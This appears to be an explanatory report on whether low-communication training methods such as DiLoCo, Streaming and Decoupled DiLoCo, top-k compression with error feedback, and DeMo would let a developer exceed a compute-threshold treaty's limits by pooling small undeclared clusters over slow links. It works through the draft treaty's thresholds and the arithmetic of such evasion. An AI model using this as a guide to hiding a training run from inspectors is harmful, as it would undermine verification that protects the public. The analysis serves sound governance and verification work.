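# Low-communication and decentralized AI training as a threat to compute-threshold treaties

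## What does a compute-threshold treaty count?

A compute-threshold treaty is a proposed international agreement that would hold back artificial intelligence by capping the computing power, or "compute", that a developer may use to train a model. Treaty drafters favor limits on compute because the most capable models have needed thousands of specialized chips, and a building full of those chips uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. If inspectors can find and watch every large installation, they can check whether anyone is training a model above the cap.

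That reasoning assumes that a large training run needs a large site. Over the past several years, researchers have developed low-communication training methods, which let several sites train one model while exchanging far less data than standard training requires. Ordinary internet connections may then be enough to link the sites. If the methods work well enough, a developer could exceed the cap by splitting a run among sites too small for the treaty to cover, and inspectors would have no reason to visit any of them.

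No treaty with a compute threshold is in force as of December 2026. The most fully drafted proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. They concede that the political will for it does not exist, as do Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) in a version published under the same title in July. Diplomacy is at an even earlier stage. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Union was renewing its push for a global AI pact of any kind in late November.

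### How training works

A large language model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training starts with random parameter values and improves them through repeated training steps, many thousands of them in a large run. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The software measures how wrong the predictions were and calculates a gradient, which has one number for every parameter, showing in which direction and how strongly a small change in that parameter would change the error. The software then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

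Each step takes a vast number of multiplications and additions on decimal numbers. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. The usual estimate of this total is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. The six comes from two operations per parameter to make a prediction about a token and four more to compute the gradient. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁴ FLOP.

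FLOP, which measures the computation spent on a task, is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the computation spent on a task to the distance a car has traveled. On that analogy, a chip's FLOP per second is the speedometer reading. Even a slow chip can perform any amount of computation if it runs long enough and nobody stops it.

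Developers train models in phases. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a very large and varied body of text. Post-training then adapts the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on a narrower dataset or by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. Pre-training has historically used most of the computation, and it places the heaviest demands on the network between chips.

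### Why ordinary training favors one large site

A single chip would need centuries for a frontier training run, so developers divide the work among many chips. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which the developer makes several copies of the model, called replicas, and gives each a different share of the data. Each replica calculates a gradient from its share. The replicas then average their gradients and all apply the same update, so they are identical when the next step begins. The result is mathematically the same as if one enormous machine had processed the combined batch, so dividing the work this way does not reduce the model's quality.

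The replicas must exchange gradients at every step, and each gradient is as large as the model because it has one entry per parameter. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, stored at two bytes per number, one gradient is 140 gigabytes. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the bandwidth, or data rate, of a standard connection in a modern data center as 400 gigabits per second or more, and that of a consumer internet line as 100 megabits per second. Sending one gradient takes about three seconds over the data-center connection and about three hours over the consumer line. At the slower rate, transmission alone would take some 35 years for a run of 100,000 steps. These figures are rough because real systems use many links at once and send data while they calculate, but such refinements don't close a gap of several thousandfold.

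Keeping chips together also has practical benefits. Rahman mentions that staff can maintain all the hardware in one place, and that chips sharing memory tolerate malfunctions better, so the developer doesn't need to save the state of the run as often.

The need for electricity, however, gives developers a reason to split training across sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest runs in mid-2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much to one customer. Google combined several data centers to train Gemini Ultra, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-4.5. These were very large facilities, presumably joined by very good connections, and a treaty that required developers to declare large facilities would cover each of them. These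 runs provide little evidence about whether small sites with poor connections could train such models together.

### Distributed and decentralized training

Policy writing often treats "distributed" and "decentralized" as synonyms. Engineers once used "distributed training" for any run on more than one processor, which now describes every serious run. Kryś and colleagues propose reserving "distributed training" for training across physically distant pools of hardware under one coordinating entity. They use "decentralized training" for training on hardware that a community contributes, with no central coordinator.

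The second definition is stricter than practice. As of July 2025, by their own account, no project had completely removed central control, since a server still combined the updates or an organization still assigned the work. Classifying projects by who supplies the hardware is more useful. Distributed training then means one developer training one model at several sites, and decentralized training means many independent contributors training one model together, usually over the internet. GPT-4.5 is an example of distributed training, and INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained on chips on different continents, is an example of decentralized training.

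Distributed and decentralized training use the same algorithms but pose different problems for a verifier. A distributed run is backed by a company or state that paid for all the chips, employs the technicians and can be sanctioned. A decentralized run may have participants in dozens of countries, and Kryś and colleagues worry that nobody could switch off a fully peer-to-peer version, in which the participants' machines coordinate among themselves and replace any that drop out. But a project that depends on volunteers has to recruit them, which is hard to do in secret. The covert, well-funded program that treaty drafters fear most would be distributed.

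### The run and the hardware

A treaty can set limits on two quantities. A training threshold limits the total FLOP of one run. A cluster threshold sets how much hardware one networked installation can contain before its owner must declare it and open it to monitoring.

One argument for counting FLOP is that developers can estimate it before a training run starts. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, and by then it is too late to ban a dangerous one. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that FLOP correlates reasonably well with capability and closely with cost, and that outsiders can verify the total if they can monitor the chips.

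They also admit that compute is a rough proxy. Better data or a better algorithm can produce a stronger model with less computation. Abilities can also appear abruptly as models grow. The law-journal article cites early versions of GPT-3, which could hardly do arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way tests are scored. The article concludes that a threshold should be used to select models for closer scrutiny. MIRI's draft relies much more heavily on the threshold, since it prohibits anything above that level.

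The practical weakness of a training threshold is that no satellite or inspector can see FLOP from outside a building, but chips, power lines and cooling equipment are visible. Inspectors therefore use the cluster threshold to decide where to look, and once inside they look for training runs above the training threshold.

### Thresholds already in law

So far, laws with compute thresholds have imposed duties on developers who exceed them but have not banned exceeding them. The first was US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP from October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra safety obligations (European Commission, *Article 51*). California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting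 rules on developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The European and Californian rules are both in effect in December 2026. The EU amended its Act this year, mainly to postpone rules for high-risk applications, and began enforcing the obligations for general-purpose models on 2 August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January, and the state may go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release of 18 November, sets out recommendations for mandatory standards and a state power to order emergency shutdowns, none of which is yet law.

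Article 51 and SB 53's 10²⁶ threshold both apply to a training run's total compute, regardless of where the hardware is. Splitting a run among sites does not change its FLOP total, so it gives a developer no legal exemption. But it may make a false declaration harder to catch, which matters much more under a treaty between states that distrust each other than under a law addressed to a few well-known companies.

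### The numbers in the draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the Strict Threshold, and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Other runs above 10²² FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, need advance approval. The developer must hand over the code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and inspectors from both the United States and China, physically present at the facility, must agree in writing before training starts. Anyone may train freely below 10²² FLOP. The draft counts operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or as the raw number in the developer's chosen format, whichever is higher, so developers can't lower the official total by using less precise arithmetic.

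The drafters argue that the limit should sit below the models that existed when they wrote, because nobody knows how much computation would produce a superintelligence and setting the limit too high would be an irreversible mistake. Their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), which was near the state of the art in August 2025. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. The drafters also want the margin to allow for progress in algorithms. By one estimate they cite, the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and MIRI thinks the recent pace is faster.

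The lower limit for post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers have published the parameters of many of them. A treaty cannot recall the published copies, but it can forbid large modifications, so the draft classes any further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far looked harmless, and a hobbyist would not use that much compute by accident.

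The draft measures hardware against NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed (or, since a revision in April 2026, of memory) is a "covered chip cluster". Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, every covered cluster must be in a declared site, a facility reported to the treaty body and open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. A lower limit would be safer if it could be enforced, but small clusters are hard to find, and MIRI concedes that even clusters of 16 probably cannot be monitored reliably.

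### How the two limits depend on each other

The figure of 16 makes sense only next to the FLOP limits. The time a cluster needs for a run is the run's FLOP divided by the cluster's effective speed:

time = FLOP of the run ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent, which they call realistic but optimistic, and 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 runs about twice as fast as at 16 bits, or roughly 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sixteen of them then deliver 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The largest cluster that may stay undeclared would reach the draft's limits after these times:

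| Limit | FLOP | What the draft requires above it | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² | Advance approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ | Prohibition, for post-training | 73 days |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ | Prohibition, for any training run | 730 days |

In the first row, someone with undeclared chips could cross the Monitored Threshold in a week. The drafters accept this because they judge the resulting models to be a minor risk. The treaty's protection comes from the last row, where a training run would take two years, or four at 16-bit precision. No training run has ever lasted two years, and in that time the developer might be caught and the model might well become outdated. The middle row is more concerning than either, because a single cluster that no one has to declare could pass the post-training limit in about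 ten weeks without any splitting.

Algorithmic progress would gradually weaken this protection even if everyone kept their chips in one place. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the largest tolerable undeclared cluster must shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. This is one reason the draft also restricts research into better training algorithms, a provision its authors call controversial and normally a bad idea.

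Splitting a run weakens the same protection much faster. The formula uses the total number of chips working on the run, but the cluster threshold limits only the number at one site. If two undeclared clusters could train one model without losing efficiency, the two years would become one. Ten clusters would need 73 days. Any efficiency lost by splitting the run lengthens these times, and the size of that loss is the central technical question.

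*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, had already argued that if developers can pool small clusters for one run, a treaty has to monitor those clusters too. Scher and Thiergart gave the example of a state dividing a run on 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers, and thought a government determined to cheat would do this even if it cost 30 percent more. Those data centers would still be large. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, considers the harder case of sites with no more than 16 H100-equivalents each and concludes that newer algorithms make possible the kind of violation the draft was written to prevent.

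The draft does forbid such pooling, because its definition of a cluster includes chips "networked to perform workloads together" wherever they are. But a small set of chips is legal on its own, so an inspector who finds one would have to prove that it is connected to others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the treaty's drafters knew someone might try to join small clusters and relied on slow connections to prevent it, since developers considered consumer internet lines impractical for training. That expectation was correct for training that exchanges full gradients at every step.

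## How does DiLoCo train one model across slow links?

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) lets each replica train on its own for hundreds of steps before it exchanges anything with the others. The replicas send messages as large as those in ordinary training, but far less often. For the 70-billion-parameter model on a consumer internet line, one exchange every 500 steps would cut the transmission time of a 100,000-step run from 35 years to about 26 days.

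That saving is simple arithmetic, but it is less obvious that the resulting model will be any good. Replicas that train separately drift apart, and nothing guarantees that combining them will produce a better model than any one alone. Researchers had already partly answered this question for local SGD, the older method that DiLoCo builds on.

### Local SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard training loop, which uses a random batch of data at each step. In local SGD, several replicas start from the same parameters and each runs this loop on its own data. After every H steps, the synchronization interval, they average their parameters entry by entry and continue from the average. Local SGD is the same as ordinary data parallelism if H is 1, and the replicas average their parameters only once, at the end, if H is the length of the whole run.

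Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, worked out how large H, the number of steps between exchanges, can be for convex problems, in which every downhill path leads to the lowest error. If k replicas train for T steps and each processes b examples per step, H can grow in proportion to √(T/(kb)). For large T, each gradient still contributes as much to training as it would if the replicas synchronized at every step. Making a run four times as long therefore doubles the H it can use, and using four times as many replicas halves it.

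The proof relies on the fact that the squared distance between a replica and the average of all replicas grows at most with the square of H. While the replicas stay close together, the random errors in their gradients largely cancel, as they do in data parallelism. If H is too large, the replicas calculate their gradients at points too far apart for the average to be useful.

A neural network's error is not convex, so Stich's theorem doesn't cover language models, and the non-convex result he cites permits only shorter intervals. Results in practice were mixed too. Researchers had been averaging separately trained copies since at least 2010, according to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026). Google researchers used the idea in 2017 for federated learning, in which phones train a shared model without uploading their owners' data. But when Ortiz and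 colleagues tried local SGD on a large image-recognition task in 2021, it performed poorly with 16 or more replicas.

### One round of DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, kept the separate training and changed what happens at the exchange. Their method uses two optimizers, an optimizer being the rule that turns a gradient into a change of parameters. The inner optimizer is AdamW, the usual choice for language models, which adapts the step size for each parameter. The outer optimizer runs only at the exchanges. One round has five steps:

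1. Each of the k replicas starts from the shared parameters, θ.
2. Replica i takes H steps with the inner optimizer on its own share of the data, without contact with the others, and ends with parameters θᵢ.
3. Replica i calculates its pseudo-gradient: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k
5. The outer optimizer updates a velocity, v, and then the shared parameters:
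   v_new = μv + Δ
   θ_new = θ − η(Δ + μv_new)

The next round starts from θ_new. The sites send data to each other only in step 4. Each θ, Δ and v is a list with one number per parameter, and the formulas apply to each entry separately. The pseudo-gradient is the starting parameter values minus the ending ones, because an optimizer subtracts the gradient it receives.

The velocity starts at zero and accumulates past pseudo-gradients, with older ones counting for less. The momentum coefficient μ sets how quickly they fade, and the outer learning rate η scales the step. Douillard and colleagues used μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7 throughout. The form of momentum in step 5, which adds the updated velocity to the current pseudo-gradient, comes from the mathematician Yurii Nesterov. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the step reduces to θ_new = θ − Δ, which is the plain average of the replicas.

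Suppose a model has a single parameter with the value 10, and two replicas train it. After H steps, the first replica has moved it to 8 and the second to 9. Their pseudo-gradients are 2 and 1, and the average is 1.5. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 8.5. DiLoCo gives:

v_new = 0.9 × 0 + 1.5 = 1.5

θ_new = 10 − 0.7 × (1.5 + 0.9 × 1.5) = 8.005

Momentum speeds up steady progress and damps back-and-forth movement. Both replicas begin the second round at 8.005. If their average pseudo-gradient is 1.5 again, the velocity rises to 2.85 and the outer step grows from 2.0 to 2.8. If the replicas instead move back up by 1.5 on average, the old velocity and the new pseudo-gradient nearly cancel, and the parameter rises by only 1.1.

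### Why the outer step beats plain averaging

Douillard and colleagues tuned and compared several outer optimizers, and Nesterov momentum did best. Plain gradient descent, which amounts to averaging, did poorly. Adam, a close relative of the inner optimizer, also did poorly and was unstable. They suspected that Nesterov's correction suits pseudo-gradients because each one sums up hundreds of steps, but they did not test this.

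A later measurement suggests another reason. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found that the pseudo-gradients of different replicas are almost perpendicular. The average of M perpendicular vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √M, so with eight replicas the average step is about 35 percent as long as a single replica's. Most of what cancels is probably noise from each replica's data. The remaining step is short but points in a more reliable direction, so it makes sense to go further along it, and momentum does this when successive steps point in similar directions.

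The outer step helps even with a single replica, when there is nothing to average. Douillard and colleagues had one replica calculate its own pseudo-gradient and take an outer step every 500 training steps. It learned faster and ended up a better model than under ordinary training, and the method required no communication.

*Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025) proves that Nesterov acceleration in the outer loop makes the error from drift shrink faster with more rounds than it does in local SGD. The proof assumes a simpler inner optimizer than AdamW, which developers use, so it only partly covers DiLoCo in practice.

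### The 2023 experiment

In their main test, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text. After 24,000 steps of ordinary training, eight replicas of the model each trained for another 64,000 steps, in 128 rounds of 500. To make the task harder, the researchers sorted the text into clusters of similar documents and gave each replica a different kind. They measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so a lower score is better.

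| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Computation | Time | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | None | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism with an eightfold batch | 8× | 1× | Every step | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with eight replicas | 8× | 1× | Every 500 steps | 15.02 |
| One replica, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | None | 14.72 |

DiLoCo produced a slightly better model than data parallelism with the same computation and time, and 500 times less communication. One replica doing the same computation in sequence produced a better model than DiLoCo did, but took eight times as long (last row). Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that spreading the work makes each FLOP improve the model less, and adding replicas beyond eight brought little further improvement.

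With H = 1,000, DiLoCo's replicas exchanged updates a twentieth as often as with H = 50, but perplexity was only 2.9 percent higher. Randomly discarding half of all updates raised perplexity by 2.1 percent. When the number of replicas changed during training, the final quality depended on the total computation and hardly at all on when it was available. A treaty verifier therefore can't assume that a split run would fail because its connections were unreliable or its sites joined and left during training.

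However, the largest model in the paper had only 400 million parameters, and the leading models of the time were about a thousand times larger. Faster replicas also had to wait for the slowest one. And because the replicas exchanged every parameter at once, the connection was idle for most of the run, and the chips had to wait during each exchange.

### Streaming DiLoCo

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second weakness with three changes. The first divides the model into fragments of a few layers each, which the replicas exchange in turn. With two fragments and H = 100, for instance, the replicas exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Each parameter still goes 100 steps between exchanges, so the total traffic is the same, but sending it in smaller portions lowers the peak bandwidth,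 the highest data rate the connection must sustain.

Second, the replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the combined version arrives, each replica has trained for a few more steps, so it either blends the incoming fragment with its own newer one or overwrites its own. The incoming fragment is slightly out of date, but in tests on a 500-million-parameter model, delays of up to ten steps raised the error by less than 0.2 percent. Third, the replicas send each number with only four bits, a form of gradient compression that reduces total traffic.

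The researchers compared Streaming DiLoCo with data parallelism by training a model with one billion parameters on up to 250 billion tokens. At the largest budget, both methods reached a loss of 2.45 (loss is the prediction error that training minimizes). Streaming DiLoCo scored slightly higher on two tests of reasoning and about two points lower on a third. Data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes, about 400 times as much as Streaming DiLoCo's 11. Exchanging every 100 steps reduced the traffic a hundredfold, and compression reduced it another fourfold. Each fragment had 3 of the model's 24 layers, so peak bandwidth was an eighth of what sending the whole model at once would have required. These runs had only two replicas, which is the easiest case.

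For larger models, Douillard and colleagues used a simulator to estimate how much time chips spend calculating and how much they spend waiting. To keep chips busy 95 percent of the time, Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 gigabits per second for models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, while data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second respectively. Streaming DiLoCo's requirement barely rises with model size because the calculation in each step grows faster than the amount of data to send, which leaves more time to send it. If this holds in practice, slow links don't hinder large models more than small ones. The simulator covers only the connections between data centers, not those inside them.

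Each replica also needs enough memory to hold the entire model and the inner optimizer's records, which together take up more than 1,100 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. A site with too few chips to store that much cannot run a replica by itself, however good its connection.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still keeps the replicas in step, so a broken chip at one site can delay all the others. In April 2026, Google released Decoupled DiLoCo, which groups each replica with the chips that train it into a "learner". Learners never wait for each other. A central synchronizer holds the shared parameters and the outer optimizer, and it runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips.

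After every step, a learner reports to the synchronizer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. It then collects and combines those learners' versions of the fragment, applies the outer optimizer and sends out the result while training continues. A learner that processed more tokens, or more tokens per step, has more weight in the combination. The synchronizer leaves offline learners out of the update. A learner that returns after a long absence copies the current state from a healthy learner.

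In most of the team's tests, the quorum was a single learner, so training could continue as long as one was working. By itself, such a low quorum harms the model, because the synchronizer tends to proceed with one learner's update at a time. The team therefore added a grace window, in which the synchronizer uses otherwise idle time to wait briefly for more learners to contribute.

In a test on mixed hardware, the grace window kept the chips fully busy with little change in the model's average scores. Eight learners trained a model with two billion parameters, four on one kind of Google's TPU chips and four on another. The slowest learners ran 18 percent behind the fastest, with further random variation added. When the synchronizer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time and the model averaged 54.4 on text tests and 37.6 on image tests. With a quorum of one and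 no grace window, useful time rose to 100 percent, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. Adding the window kept useful time at 100 percent and brought the scores back up to 55.3 and 37.0. A developer can therefore combine unequal chips in one run, so a treaty can't treat a mixed collection of older hardware as useless for training.

#### Training through hardware failures

Google puts the most emphasis on its figure for useful time when chips keep failing. The team trained a five-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which is about 3 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND rule. That is above the draft treaty's Monitored Threshold and about one-thirtieth of the level it prohibits. The training ran on roughly a thousand real chips, but the failures came from a simulation of 1.2 million chips, where each chip failed once a year on average and so some chip failed about every 26 seconds.

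Under these conditions, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners spent 88 percent of the time on useful work. Data parallelism reached 58 percent, even in an "elastic" version that drops the broken group of chips and resumes with the rest. A chart in Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), shows data parallelism at 27 percent, but in the paper that figure is for a system without elasticity, so 58 percent is the fairer comparison.

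Decoupled DiLoCo and data parallelism produced models of about equal measured quality. With simulated failures, the Decoupled DiLoCo model averaged 69.8 on text tests against 69.7 for data parallelism, and 58.6 on image tests against 59.4. In a separate comparison without failures, the largest Decoupled DiLoCo model, with nine billion parameters, was again slightly ahead on text (by 0.2 points) and behind on images (by about a point). Five-billion-parameter models from both methods also received the same light post-training. Without simulated failures, the Decoupled DiLoCo model then did worse on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) and much better on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8).

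Resistance to failure would be most valuable to companies with very large clusters. A small covert site would gain little from it, because a few dozen chips rarely fail. But the same design also lets a run use sites that are available only part of the time. In one experiment, raising the number of learners from 4 to 16 for part of the run cut training time by 38 percent with no clear loss of quality.

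#### Bandwidth in simulation and in practice

The announcement also contrasts 0.84 gigabits per second for Decoupled DiLoCo with 198 for data parallelism. Both numbers come from a simulation of the five-billion-parameter model and give the bandwidth that would keep chips calculating 95 percent of the time. They depend heavily on the assumptions, as the team's other simulated cases make clear:

| Gigabits per second needed | 2 data centers, 1-second steps | 8 data centers, 1-second steps | 8 data centers, 5-second steps |
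|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 113 | 198 | 40 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit updates | 1.9 | 3.3 | 0.68 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit updates | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.17 |

In the middle column, the new training method cuts the required connection speed 60-fold, and compression cuts it by another factor of four. Slower steps reduce it further because they leave more time for each exchange. Sites with fewer chips take longer to complete a step of a given size, so they can use slower connections, but the whole run takes longer.

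The team also tested the method over real distances by training a 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners in four regions of the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. According to Douillard, the connections between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet links between data centers can roughly provide. The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data center, because each exchange fit within the time of a single training step. Data parallelism over the same connections was more than 20 times slower according to the announcement, and 10 to 20 times slower or more according to the paper. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", since a company that planned to use data parallelism across regions would have reserved more bandwidth.

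This run is Google's best evidence that distance alone no longer prevents joint training. It is weaker evidence about the sites that most concern a treaty's drafters, because the learners were in data centers that a treaty would require Google, one of the world's largest operators, to declare, and their connections were 20 to 50 times faster than a 100-megabit consumer line.

### Where the newest variants are heading

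Since June 2026, several groups have published further variants, mostly to cut the remaining waiting time and the number of exchanges. *AutoLoCo* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the synchronization interval during training. The method reached a slightly lower loss than DiLoCo with 73 exchanges instead of 100. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) examines whether a better way of combining the replicas' updates could recover the quality lost by averaging them.

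In a June paper, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues replace exact averaging with approximate mixing, for example between random pairs of replicas. A failed connection then slightly weakens the mixing, whereas in the original DiLoCo it can abort the whole exchange. They tested models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. In *LACCO*, Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026) run the entire exchange while training continues, without using out-of-date updates, so far with at most 16 replicas and half a billion parameters. Neither method depends on compressing the updates, and both groups expect that adding compression could reduce traffic further.

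## How far can the data sent between sites be cut?

DiLoCo reduces how often sites exchange updates, but without compression each update is still as large as the model. For the largest models, that is too much for an ordinary internet line. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of a model with 671 billion parameters. That is the size of DeepSeek-V3, whose training run was about three times as large as the draft treaty would allow. Each site in the example can upload 60 megabits per second, which Epoch AI considers typical for consumers.

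In ordinary data parallelism, each site sends and receives one number per parameter at every step. At 32 bits per number, this takes:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8.3 days

DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 235,000 steps, so transmission alone would take about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000. If the sites exchanged updates only every 100 steps, transmission would still take 53 years. Gradient compression shrinks the messages by using fewer bits for each number or leaving out most of the numbers.

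### Fewer bits per number

Quantization rounds each number to one of a few permitted values. Two bits allow only four values, compared with about four billion for 32 bits. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-bit scheme in which the sender sorts the numbers into four bins by value, then transmits each number's bin and a table of the four bin averages. The receiver replaces each number with its bin's average.

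Rounding updates to two bits did almost no harm in tests. A model with 512 million parameters reached a loss of 2.70 with two-bit updates, the same as with 32-bit ones. With one-bit updates the loss was 4.79, so training had effectively failed. Quantization alone can therefore shrink 32-bit messages about 16-fold, which would cut the 53 years to a little over three.

### Fewer numbers

Sparsification leaves most of the numbers out of the message. The sender can choose which to include at random or send only the k largest, a rule called top-k. Large numbers matter more. When Sarfi and colleagues sent about 3 percent of the numbers, the loss was 2.70 with top-k and 2.98 with a random choice.

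Top-k has a hidden cost, because the receiver must also learn where each number belongs. To keep these addresses short, Sarfi and colleagues divide the model's parameters into blocks of 4,096 and pick the largest entries within each block, so an address needs only 12 bits. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used this scheme to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. They sent 64 entries per block, each with two bits for its value and 12 for its address:

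compression = (4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Addresses make up six-sevenths of such a message. In theory they could shrink to about 7.4 bits each, which would raise the compression ratio from 146 to roughly 219, but Lidin and colleagues found that this encoding took too much extra work. Any large further saving has to come from sending fewer entries. The ratio of 146 is relative to 32-bit numbers, and the same messages are only 73 times smaller than they would be with 16-bit numbers.

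### Error feedback

If a replica sent only the largest entries of each update and discarded the rest, parameters with small but steady updates would never change. Error feedback prevents this. The replica stores whatever it did not send and adds it to the next update before selecting the largest entries again.

Suppose a model has four parameters, every round of training produces the update (5, 3, −2, 1), and the replica may send one number per round:

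| Round | New update plus leftovers | Sent | Kept for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, −2, 1 | 5 | 0, 3, −2, 1 |
| 2 | 5, 6, −4, 2 | 6 | 5, 0, −4, 2 |
| 3 | 10, 3, −6, 3 | 10 | 0, 3, −6, 3 |
| 4 | 5, 6, −8, 4 | −8 | 5, 6, 0, 4 |

Without error feedback, the replica would send the first parameter's update of 5 in every round, and the other three parameters would keep their starting values. With error feedback, three of the four parameters have received updates after four rounds. The fourth parameter's unsent updates add up until their total is the largest, and the replica then sends it, so every update is eventually sent, though some are delayed.

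In practice the leftovers fade slightly each round, so that very old information does not build up. If Δ is the new update, e the stored leftovers and β the fading factor (0.95 in Sarfi and colleagues' experiments), one round is:

a = βe + Δ

s = the quantized top-k entries of a

e_new = a − s

The replica sends s. It subtracts the rounded values it sent, so e_new contains the rounding errors as well as the omitted entries. This helps explain why two bits are enough.

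### DeMo

*DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Nous Research and the University of Texas, builds error feedback into the optimizer. Many optimizers keep a momentum buffer, a fading sum of past gradients, which in ordinary training is identical on every replica. In DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimization), each replica keeps its own buffer, sends the most important part of it, and subtracts some or all of what it sent from the buffer. The rest stays in the buffer, so the replica needs no extra memory to store it.

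Before choosing what to send, the replica applies a discrete cosine transform, which the JPEG image format also uses. The transform rewrites each block of 64 by 64 numbers as a weighted sum of 4,096 wave patterns, and the replica sends the weights of the k strongest patterns. Each pattern extends over the whole block, so even a very short message affects nearly all of the block's parameters.

Peng and colleagues trained models with about 300 million and one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The smaller model's replicas sent 7.5 megabytes per step, 85 times less than the 637 megabytes sent in ordinary training. The larger model's replicas sent 55 megabytes per step instead of 2,417, or 44 times less. Both models scored slightly higher than their ordinarily trained counterparts on three tests of common sense and school science. With a single pattern per block, the larger model's traffic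 fell about 700-fold, and its score dropped two points on one test and rose one point on each of the others.

These results may overstate DeMo's performance. Peng and colleagues used recommended learning rates for ordinary training because tuning them over full runs would have taken too much compute. When Sarfi and colleagues trained their 512-million-parameter model with DeMo, its loss was 2.83, against 2.69 for ordinary training. They were comparing DeMo with a method of their own, so neither test is neutral.

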